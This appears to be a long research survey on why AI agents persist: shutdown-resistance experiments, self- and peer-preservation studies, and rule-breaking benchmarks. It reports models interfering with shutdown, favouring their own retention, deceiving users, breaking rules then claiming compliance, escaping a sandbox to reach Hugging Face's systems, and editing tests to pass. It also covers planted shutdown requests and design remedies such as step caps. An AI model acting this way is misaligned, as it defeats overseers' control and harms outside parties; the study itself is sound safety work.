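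When the first message told Gemini that it might receive a shutdown notice and had to comply, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining 16% of runs, its reasoning always mentioned a need to complete the main task, or at least to keep the work it had done so far. It also often suspected a trick. In 89% of these runs it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of the non-compliant runs without the instruction. (Another copy of Gemini did this classification, and people checked a sample.)

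The researchers then rewrote the first message to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else. Compliance reached 100% and stayed there when they told the model that the shutdown would also wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. Given the same messages, o3 and o4-mini always complied, in 500 runs each. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, also found no resistance from o4-mini with the clarified instructions, in 100 runs and under Palisade's looser standard.

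The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after a perfect score in 1,000 runs, or about 3% after a perfect score in 100 runs. Besides changing the order of priorities, the rewritten message told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the model how to comply.

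In the last experiment, the researchers restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is probably the most informative result, because once the task was done, only valuing their own continued running would have given the models a reason to resist. The comparison is imperfect because the models received a direct request here, whereas during the task they had received only a notice of what their next command would do.

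### Was it only ambiguity?

Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. The researchers also tested Palisade's clarified prompts in their set-up and found them less effective than their own, which they take as a further sign of how much wording matters. They say a mild preference for survival could exist, but think the set-up is too noisy to measure it.

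The explanation works well for Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, but less well for Grok 4, which DeepMind did not test. Grok 4 resisted in two thirds of trials when instructed to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. That instruction leaves little doubt that the shutdown takes priority, so the resistance looks more like giving the task too much weight than like confusion.

Thorstad notes that once the instructions were explicit, this one model accounted for most of the remaining resistance. He thinks one could even read the other twelve models' results as evidence against widespread resistance. He also notes that the task was harmless, so the study can't show what a model would do if its actions were catastrophic. But his argument relies on results with the instruction in the user's message. The same kind of instruction was less effective in the system prompt, where developers usually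 put their safety rules. ScienceAlert lists Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, codex-mini, o3 and GPT-5 as models that sometimes resisted despite an instruction not to.

A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that ambiguity and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations. If a model works out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing and acts to avoid that, it is already doing what theorists predicted. Clear instructions may just outweigh the reasoning for now, and the commenter expected training on longer tasks to strengthen the reasoning.

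One of the researchers replied that the reasoning could be narrow, where a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the current task, or general, where training has led the model to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought that instruction-following and the narrow form were enough to explain the results, though the general form might also exist. The commenter saw no real difference between the two forms, arguing that a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

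The two accounts largely agree on what happened in the experiment. Both explain the resistance by the task, without assuming that the model values running for its own sake. They differ on whether such reasoning will spread to other situations as models improve, which no experiment with a few maths problems could settle.

### What each change can separate

The same command fetched the next problem and ended the run. A model with only a habit of continuing would, like Agent A, have run it and shut itself down. A model that interfered had identified what the command would do and done something else. A fixed pressure alone can't explain that, although training might have given these models a general habit of getting around obstacles, as Lebedev suggests.

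For the same reason, perfect compliance is hard to interpret. A model that always runs the command may be accepting the shutdown or overlooking the warning.

The table sets the main results against the three explanations.

| What the researchers changed | Result | Fixed pressure | Value on survival | Task goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual command ends the run | Several models interfere | Predicts that they run it | Fits | Fits |
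| Shutdown takes priority over the task | Resistance falls, often to zero | Predicts no change | Fits if the value is weak | Fits if the goal depends on the user's wishes |
| The model will never run again | Resistance rises | Predicts no change | Fits | Predicts no change |
| Shutdown will wipe the model, but takes priority | No resistance in three models | Fits | Fits if the value is weak | Fits |
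| Shutdown comes after the task | No resistance in three models | Predicts that they continue | Fits if the value is weak | Fits |

The goal of finishing the task explains every result except the effect of warning the model that it will never run again. An interrupted set of maths problems stays unfinished whether or not the model ever runs again, so the warning shouldn't affect a model whose only goal is to finish the problems. It might affect a model that values running, or one that was trained on many stories about machines facing their end and responds to the warning by imitating those machines.

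DeepMind's threat to wipe the model doesn't contradict this result. The clear instruction had already brought resistance to zero, and a mild preference for survival could have been present without overriding the instruction. A better test would be to make the same threat to a model that has finished its task and has no instruction about priorities. If that model resisted, a task goal could not be the reason.

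*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that conflicting instructions and accidental nudges in a test can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is caused by the test. Palisade's set-up began with a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. It is therefore a poor test for a survival drive, though it shows fairly well which instruction a model puts first.

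### Newer models, interrupted in the middle of real work

The models in those experiments date from 2025. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with a different method. They took 150 recordings of agents at work from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and real sessions between software developers and coding agents. They cut each recording off at ten different points, inserted six kinds of request to stop at each point, one at a time, and noted how each model responded, for a total of 63,000 tests.

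A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers counted it as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or kept working, so their measure covers much milder behaviour than interfering with a shutdown mechanism. They also ran two versions without the signature check. One repeated the genuine requests as plain text. In the other, they planted a shutdown request in files or query results that the model read during its task. An outsider might have put it there, so the right response was to ignore it.

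| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer sessions | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
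| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

(All columns but the last show how often the model failed to comply with a genuine request.)

Much of the apparent resistance here is probably caution. Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench when it couldn't check them, and none when it could. It also ignored all but one of the planted requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most requests of both kinds, which makes it easy to control for its operator, but also for anyone else who can add text to its input.

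Caution doesn't explain all of the resistance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a fifth of the non-compliant responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action, which is barely resistance. In others, the model clearly put the work first. For example, Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

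A second model sorted the responses by stated reason. In 12% to 26% of them, depending on the dataset, the reason was that the task came first, and in another 5% to 14% it was that the task was nearly finished. None of the main categories was about the model's own survival, though a remaining category, with 8% to 17% of responses, combined various other reasons. Again, the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

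The wording of the requests gives some evidence that doesn't depend on what the models said. In all three datasets, non-compliance was lowest when the request said that the requesting team had cancelled the model's task. In the developer sessions the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop now. Neither message mentioned switching off the model. We would expect this difference if the model was working for the sake of the task, because cancellation makes the work less valuable without changing the value of continuing to run. The two messages also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean devaluation test, but it is consistent with DeepMind's result with finished tasks.

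Some of the non-compliance also fits a fixed pressure not to stop. When there was no signature check, the model issued its next command without stopping or refusing in 77% of the non-compliant responses. When there was a check, the model gave no reason for continuing in more than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench. In these cases, unlike in Palisade's, carrying on with the routine did keep the model working, so either a habit of continuing the pattern in its context or a task goal would be enough to explain them.

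Biyani and colleagues note that their tests would count an agent as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown. Their low rates therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6 would leave a shutdown mechanism alone in Palisade's set-up. Neither their study nor the earlier ones tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4.

### Replacement without a task to finish

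In all these tests, the unfinished task gives the model a reason to continue besides survival. Some researchers have tried to separate the two by setting them against each other or by leaving out the task.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) set survival against task completion in a simulated world where the agent had to fetch a treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction only 33.3% of the time. The study describes its findings as evidence of a genuine survival instinct, but a rate of exactly one third for four models suggests a small number of runs. An agent that expected the poison to kill it before it reached the treasure would also have had no task-related reason to go in. Finally, only a simulated character was at risk, and its death need not have any consequence for the model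 that controls it.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested models for self-preservation without giving them a task to finish. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly higher on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the system in use when it played that system, and switching when it played the replacement. A model that considered only the scores would give the same answer in both roles, so its rate would be zero.

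Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The rate was 77.7% for a fast, non-reasoning version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When playing the old system, models often raised integration costs or risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the new system. The bias was strongest when the scores were close. It persisted when the old system was a known security risk, with the standard Qwen3-30B model still at 78.4%.

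A task goal can't explain this, because there is nothing to finish. A value on survival might, but the model may also just be arguing for whichever system it plays, as a lawyer would. In that case, it would favor its own side too much both as the current system and as the replacement. Migliarini and colleagues had the models judge the same scenarios as outsiders, and found that their verdicts as the replacement mostly matched their verdicts as outsiders. In the most biased models, the verdicts that differed were those given as the current system. This is some evidence against pure advocacy, though playing the current system may also bring out the reluctance to change that incumbents show in human writing.

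The effect also depends heavily on the prompt. An instruction to accept replacement cut the rate for the standard Qwen3-30B from 76.6% to 32.1%, and the rate for its reasoning version from 33.2% to 3.2%. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rates by 8.7 and 16.5 percentage points, respectively. A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgment. In trials that used real models' names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

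### Protecting another model

Some models go to more trouble to keep other models running than to keep themselves running, which is odd if they value their own running. Yujin Potter and colleagues at two University of California campuses gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another AI model's shutdown. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that all seven acted to protect the other model in some runs, for example by deceiving the user or disabling the shutdown. The researchers call this peer-preservation.

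*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang, 2026) compared the two kinds of behaviour in four models. When GPT-4o had to decide about its own shutdown and no other model was mentioned, it preserved itself in 1% of cases. The rate rose to 43% when the scenario included another model. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 2% to 83%. If these models strongly valued their own survival, they should have preserved themselves often even when no other model was mentioned. They seem to respond to a social situation, and the presence of another agent changes the kind of story the scenario presents.

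*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the original models, supports this reading. It confirmed that the models sometimes protect a peer, and do so more when the two have worked together well. But they protected a human employee about to lose his job about as much as an AI agent about to be shut down. Potter's team had suggested a general aversion to harming other agents and "AI solidarity" as possible explanations, and this result favours the first. It also makes peer-preservation poor evidence about self-preservation, since a model could protect others because it is averse to harming them, without being motivated to preserve itself.

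## What do persistent agents do when a task cannot be finished within the rules?

A rule, like a shutdown, can keep an agent from finishing its task. If the only way to finish is forbidden, the task is impossible within the rules, and an agent that follows them has to stop and report what is missing.

### Office work with a rule in the way

Lee and colleagues built Unfinished-Bench around this kind of conflict. This is the test in which pressure to complete a task roughly doubled the number of tool calls. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven invented organisations. In each scenario, a user hands over an ordinary piece of work and leaves. The agent can't fully reach the goal without touching one item it must leave alone, such as a payment that lacks an approval or a mailbox under a legal hold. Everyone who could give permission is away, and the agent has no tool for asking them. It can either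 do most of the work and report what it left undone, or break the rule and finish.

Each scenario comes in three versions. In one, the rule is in an internal document that the task points to. In another, the user states the same rule in the request. The third has no rule, to check whether a model would take the action when nothing forbids it. Lee and colleagues ran the two versions with a rule both with the completion instructions and re-prompts ("with persistence") and without them. Including the control runs, there were 13,968 runs on 12 openly available models. A program checked whether the protected item had changed, so no judge had to decide what counted as a violation.

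The table shows how often agents broke the rule, on average and for four of the models.

| Model | Rule in a document, no persistence | Rule in a document, persistence | Rule from the user, no persistence | Rule from the user, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
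| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Violation rates differed widely between models. Without persistence, six models broke rules placed in a document in at least half of their runs, and the other six did so in no more than 6.2%. Persistence raised the rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and 14 of those increases were statistically significant. The position of the rule had a larger effect than persistence. Agents broke a rule five to seven times as often when it was in a document as when the user had stated it, while persistence increased violations of document rules by about a third.

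The agents had nearly always seen the rule they broke. With persistence, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output. In a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written down the rule before breaking it in 87. For example, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. At first it stopped and reported the missing signature. After the second re-prompt, it noted that an emergency option was meant for payments the bank had returned, then used that option anyway. When the user had stated the rule in the request, the model followed it through all six re-prompts.

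An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it broke a rule. Lee and colleagues sampled 20 violations from Gemma 4 26B's runs, and in 12 of them the agent reported that it had complied. Qwen 3.8 27B did this in none of its 10 sampled violations. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update to thousands of subscribers without the required sign-off, then reported that the update was still a draft.

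### Is it the extra turn or the instruction?

Each re-prompt first stated that the message was automatic and didn't come from the user, then told the agent to keep going until it had finished. In a control condition, the harness left out the completion instructions at the start and sent only the first part of the re-prompt each time the agent stopped. The agent therefore got extra turns but no instruction to use them to finish the task.

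In 23 of the 24 combinations, the violation rate in this condition did not differ significantly from the rate without persistence. The exception was gpt-oss-120b with the rule in a document, where the rate rose from 62.9% to 75.3%. With 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. The agents also did little extra work, making a median of 24 tool calls, two more than without persistence.

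A loop that only restarts the model puts close to the minimum pressure on it not to stop, and here it had little effect. Violations rose when the harness also gave the model instructions on what to aim for. However, the control condition removed both the opening instructions and the second half of each re-prompt, so it doesn't test how an extra turn alone would affect an agent that had already been told to finish. Each comparison also used only 97 pairs of runs, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

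The timing of the violations also suggests that the opening instructions matter. In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence, and in half of those it did so before any re-prompt arrived. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each combination of model, task and condition ran only once. The published rates imply that in about 84 other pairs, the agent broke the rule only in the run without persistence. Even so, a developer who switched off the re-prompts but kept the opening instructions would probably still see many of the added violations.

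Lee and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to classify the reasons that agents gave in a sample of runs. An agent could give several reasons. In runs with persistence, the agents cited the user's goal in 83% of violations, the completion sentence in the opening message in 42%, and the re-prompt in 37%. The agents read the re-prompt as the user's permission in only 4 of 91 cases. So they mostly knew that the rule still applied, and put finishing the task first.

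All of these runs used the same harness, and none used a proprietary model. The persistence came entirely from the prompts and the harness, so the results may not apply to models trained to work for long periods.

### Models trained to keep going

One persistent agent, a long-running OpenAI model, spent an hour looking for a way past its sandbox where earlier models had given up. OpenAI had given it a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the benchmark's rules, participants were supposed to submit them on the public site GitHub, so the model submitted them there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

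The model could have completed this task by posting to Slack and stopping. Its choice differs from the usual pattern in Unfinished-Bench, where agents were much more likely to override a document than a user. In both cases, though, the agent tended to follow the instruction that gave it more to do. This is only one incident, so the model may have misread which instructions applied.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and got around a security check to do so. It described this in its comments to the user, so it apparently wasn't trying to hide it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after these incidents and later restored it with new safeguards.

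### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were not supposed to have contact with each other or free access to the internet. Some of them exploited software flaws and exposed login details to reach each other, then the internet, and finally the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

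In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no model had ever produced a correct answer, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that agents mostly looked for help when they were stuck.

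A task that no model has solved may still be possible, and the available estimates of how many tasks are impossible don't agree. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its targets (roughly 270 to 360 tasks) can't be broken into through the specified weakness. If that is right, models have produced correct answers to at least 70 of those tasks, perhaps by getting the flag another way.

OpenAI also found that agents could be more likely to join the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget. An agent that works longer has more time to find the board, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes an agent more willing to break rules.

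Training probably contributed to this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular "updated" date and hour, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gained control of the underlying system and changed the time there, and the training program rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

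A model with the same training can behave differently in different settings. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its Codex product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. With this setup, the model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level.

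### What were the agents after?

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why agents joined the attack. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face.

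The agents with impossible tasks still wanted the automatic scorer to pass them. Within hours, the group had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, the agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. Many hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how it worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already computed. Instead, doubt about whether they would pass kept them working, as in the paperclip argument.

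Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag each one's reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
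| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while the investigators think learning about the scorer was the more important motive. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. None of the tags is about staying in operation, although the tagging wasn't designed to test for that.

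Some agents even risked or ended their own runs to help the others. Several of the group's experiments could crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of completing its task, and agents volunteered for them or let other agents persuade them. Many had little of their budget left, so they weren't giving up much. A stronger case is an agent that agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left. It expected the scorer to disqualify it anyway, and reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". (The investigators couldn't determine how this experiment turned out.)

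Agent B, which values every step it runs, would never have agreed to this, and an agent that only had a habit of continuing would have kept working. But an agent that wants a passing score has little use for a large budget once it believes it can't get that score.

Another agent refused a risk of this kind. It had proposed one of the experiments itself but dropped out minutes before submitting its answer, estimating the possible benefit at under 5% and the risk at perhaps more than 20%. The midnight agent weighed its riskier checks the same way.

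Another agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but then apparently did so. Its hesitation could reflect a weak attachment to running, or to whatever chance of success the budget still offered.

Concern for their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Agent C, which cares only about its own report, would have no reason to share discoveries that didn't help it, but these agents often shared such discoveries. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents when they have a tool for it, and thinks this training carried over to the message board. The agents' cooperation also differed from the peer-preservation that Potter's team reported, because some agents pressed others to end their runs.

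The agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to. As in Unfinished-Bench, agents often continued even though they knew the rule.

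The investigators give several reasons for caution. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they had no time to check the table of reasons carefully. They had no access to the research model, so they couldn't test a motive by changing the situation and running the agents again. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they believe they disclosed any important removals. Wijk and colleagues also say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

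Another limitation is that most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so an agent that recognised its task as impossible and quietly gave up would probably not be among them. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about why agents joined in, but not about how often persistent agents do so.

### Cheating when there is no way out

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied impossible tasks under more controlled conditions in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming problems from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. Correct code fails the test, so any agent that passes must have cheated, for instance by editing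 the test or treating 7 as a special case.

The agents had instructions to follow the specification, and to stop and explain the problem if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected result, and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated much less on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are smaller, doing so on 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result.

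Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the smaller problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a strict one, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate across models rose from 33% to 38%, and the share of ordinary tasks they solved rose from 80% to 83%.

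In the main experiments, the harness required agents to complete a fixed number of turns. The strict prompt told them to stop, but stopping didn't end the run. Zhong and colleagues then added a real stop action, a phrase that asked for human intervention and ended the run immediately. With contradictory SWE-bench tests, this changed the OpenAI models' behaviour dramatically:

| Model | Cheated without the exit | Cheated with the exit |
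|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

The effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated in 50% of these tasks, was much smaller.

Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have depended on the lack of a way out. If these models had valued running for its own sake, they would have had a reason to avoid an exit that ended the run. A fixed habit of never stopping would have kept them from using it too. The models were told to use the exit if the task contained an error, so part of the effect may have come from this extra reminder. The result for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that offering an exit isn't enough for every model.

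### What happens inside a model as it fails?

Repeated failure may also change a model's internal activity in a way that makes cheating more likely. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity on the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. They could then measure how active a vector was while the model worked on something else, or strengthen it artificially, which they call steering.

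Anthropic's summary of this research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes an impossible programming task. Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within a time limit that its correct solution could not meet. The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only because of a pattern in the test data. The vector fell again once the shortcut had passed the tests.

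To test whether the vector caused the cheating or only accompanied it, the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it cheat less. This is good evidence that these vectors affect what the model does after it fails.

Their effect isn't always visible in the model's text. When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and filled its reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating by just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. So people or programs that check a model's written reasoning for cheating may miss this influence, as may studies that classify motives from transcripts.

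Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. They found no persistent activity that holds an emotional state for the assistant. The vectors represent what is relevant at a given point in the text, though the model can refer back to earlier points. They also caution that the vectors probably reflect some other features of the stories.

The "desperate" vector can also become active when a task can be finished. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a case in which this happened after Claude had used up much of its computing budget. Claude reasoned that it needed to be efficient and sensibly carried on with the remaining tasks. Activity in the vector therefore doesn't always lead to cheating, and it isn't clear that it makes a model less likely to stop. An experimenter could test this by strengthening the vector during an impossible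 task that has an exit like the one in ImpossibleBench, and counting how often the model takes the exit.

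## How can persistence be given an end?

How to end persistence depends on its cause. A cap on steps ends a re-prompt loop regardless of the model running in it. An agent that maximises its chance of success needs a goal it can treat as finished, and an agent that would interfere with its own shutdown needs a reason to allow it.

### Budgets, deadlines and exits

A budget works on any agent that can't access its harness, because the harness counts the steps and ends the loop whatever the model outputs. A time limit can also operate outside the harness. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time. If the midnight agent's login to the archive expired at six in the evening, the agent might keep calling tools until morning, but it couldn't change the archive.

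However, a cap can stop an agent in the middle of an upload. A designer might therefore warn the model that its budget is running out so that it can wrap up, but the warning can backfire. One of the stop requests that Biyani and colleagues inserted into recorded work said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and had to stop immediately. When the models had no way to verify requests, they failed to comply with this one most often, in 20.6% of cases on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. The figures for an order from a human overseer were 0.9% and 3.1%. Kimi K3 responded to one budget warning by writing that it had to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget".

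A harness could avoid this by reserving the last few steps for a handover, when the agent can only use a tool for writing a report. That would also give the agent an explicit exit. But an exit before the budget runs out works only if the model takes it, and a model rewarded only for success in training has little incentive to do so.

### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building a stopping point into the system's design. A neural network performs a fixed number of operations to produce one token, so it always finishes. A language model that writes until it generates an end marker might never finish, so developers cap the length of its output. An agent loop can still run forever, even though every call to the model ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, or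 a parameter inside the model that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

Their reason is that guaranteed halting can make a system possible to check, at least in principle. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every program whether its outputs always meet a given non-trivial standard. One difficulty is that a program may never produce an output to judge. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, a checker could in principle try all 2*ᴸ* of them. In practice this works only for tiny inputs. Fewer than 40 characters of text make 300 bits, and 2³⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

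Melo and colleagues accept that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned. Halting also doesn't guarantee that the system will stop within a practical time. Their example of a tractable limit is 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second, so a useful deadline has to be much tighter than the proof requires.

They also suggest penalising a system for running past its deadline, with a penalty larger than the highest reward it could ever earn. Suppose success adds 1 to an agent's reward and lateness subtracts 2. An agent that is one step from filing its report when time runs out should stop, because filing late would leave it with −1. But if the penalty applies only once, an agent that has already missed the deadline loses nothing more by continuing, so the penalty has to grow with every late step. The agent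 would also gain by resetting the clock, if it could.

### Paying for an honest stop

If an agent persists because only success is rewarded, a developer can also reward honest reports of failure. If the reward is 1 for success, *a* for an honest report of failure and 0 for any other ending, and effort carries no penalty, the agent should stop once its chance of success, *q*, falls below *a*.

This rule assumes that the agent can't try again and still collect the payment afterwards. If it can, another attempt is worth

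*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × *a*,

which is more than *a* whenever *q* is above zero. The agent would then keep trying on a one-in-a-million chance, just as it would without the payment. One solution is to let the payment shrink. If each attempt lowers it from, say, 0.20 to 0.19, the next attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 1.2%.

The reward for an honest report also has to exceed the expected reward from cheating. If a faked result has a 30% chance of passing the check, and passing earns 1 while failing earns 0, an honest report has to earn more than 0.3 to be the better choice. The more likely the check is to pass faked results, the more the developer has to reward honesty.

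If the reward for reporting failure is too high, the agent learns to quit early. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the agent gets a hundred tasks, each with a 40% chance of success. It earns 50 by reporting failure on all of them at once, compared with about 40 by trying, and its user gets nothing. Developers can reduce this problem in training by rewarding failure reports only on tasks they have deliberately made impossible, like those in ImpossibleBench. Quitting a feasible task then earns nothing. The lesson may not carry over to real work, though, because the agent might just learn to recognise the planted tasks.

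The evidence that models need a reward for stopping honestly is indirect. In ImpossibleBench, an option to stop that carried no reward ended most of the cheating by OpenAI's models. It reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1, which may be a better candidate for the reward.

### Aiming for enough

None of this helps much with an agent that maximises the chance of filing its report, because some doubt always remains and another check would raise that chance slightly. One alternative is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficing agent with a threshold of 95% would check the report once, raise its chance of success from 90% to 99%, and stop.

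But a threshold doesn't rank the plans that pass it. Checking the folder gives a 99% chance of success and seizing control of the archive's server might give 99.99%, and a satisficer may choose either. It could even meet its threshold by building a maximiser to do the job, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2011. The designer also has to decide what the agent does when no plan reaches 95%. If it falls back on the plan with the best chance, it becomes a maximiser again, even when the task is hopeless.

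A penalty for effort favours modest plans and, as the earlier calculation showed, even a tiny one ends the checking quickly. But it covers only measured effort. The midnight agent could write and start a small program that checks the archive every second forever, then take its own stop action. Its run would be short and its penalty small, but the checking would continue. Some extreme actions also take little effort, such as disabling a timer, which may take a single command.

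### Choosing like a careful clerk

Jessica Taylor's "Quantilizers" (2016) describes an agent, called a quantilizer, that optimises only up to a point. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted worker would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With *q* at 0.01, it behaves like a random member of the most effective 1% of workers. If no worker would ever check a report more than ten times, the quantilizer won't either.

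Taylor's main guarantee is that, for any way of measuring harm,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the base distribution.

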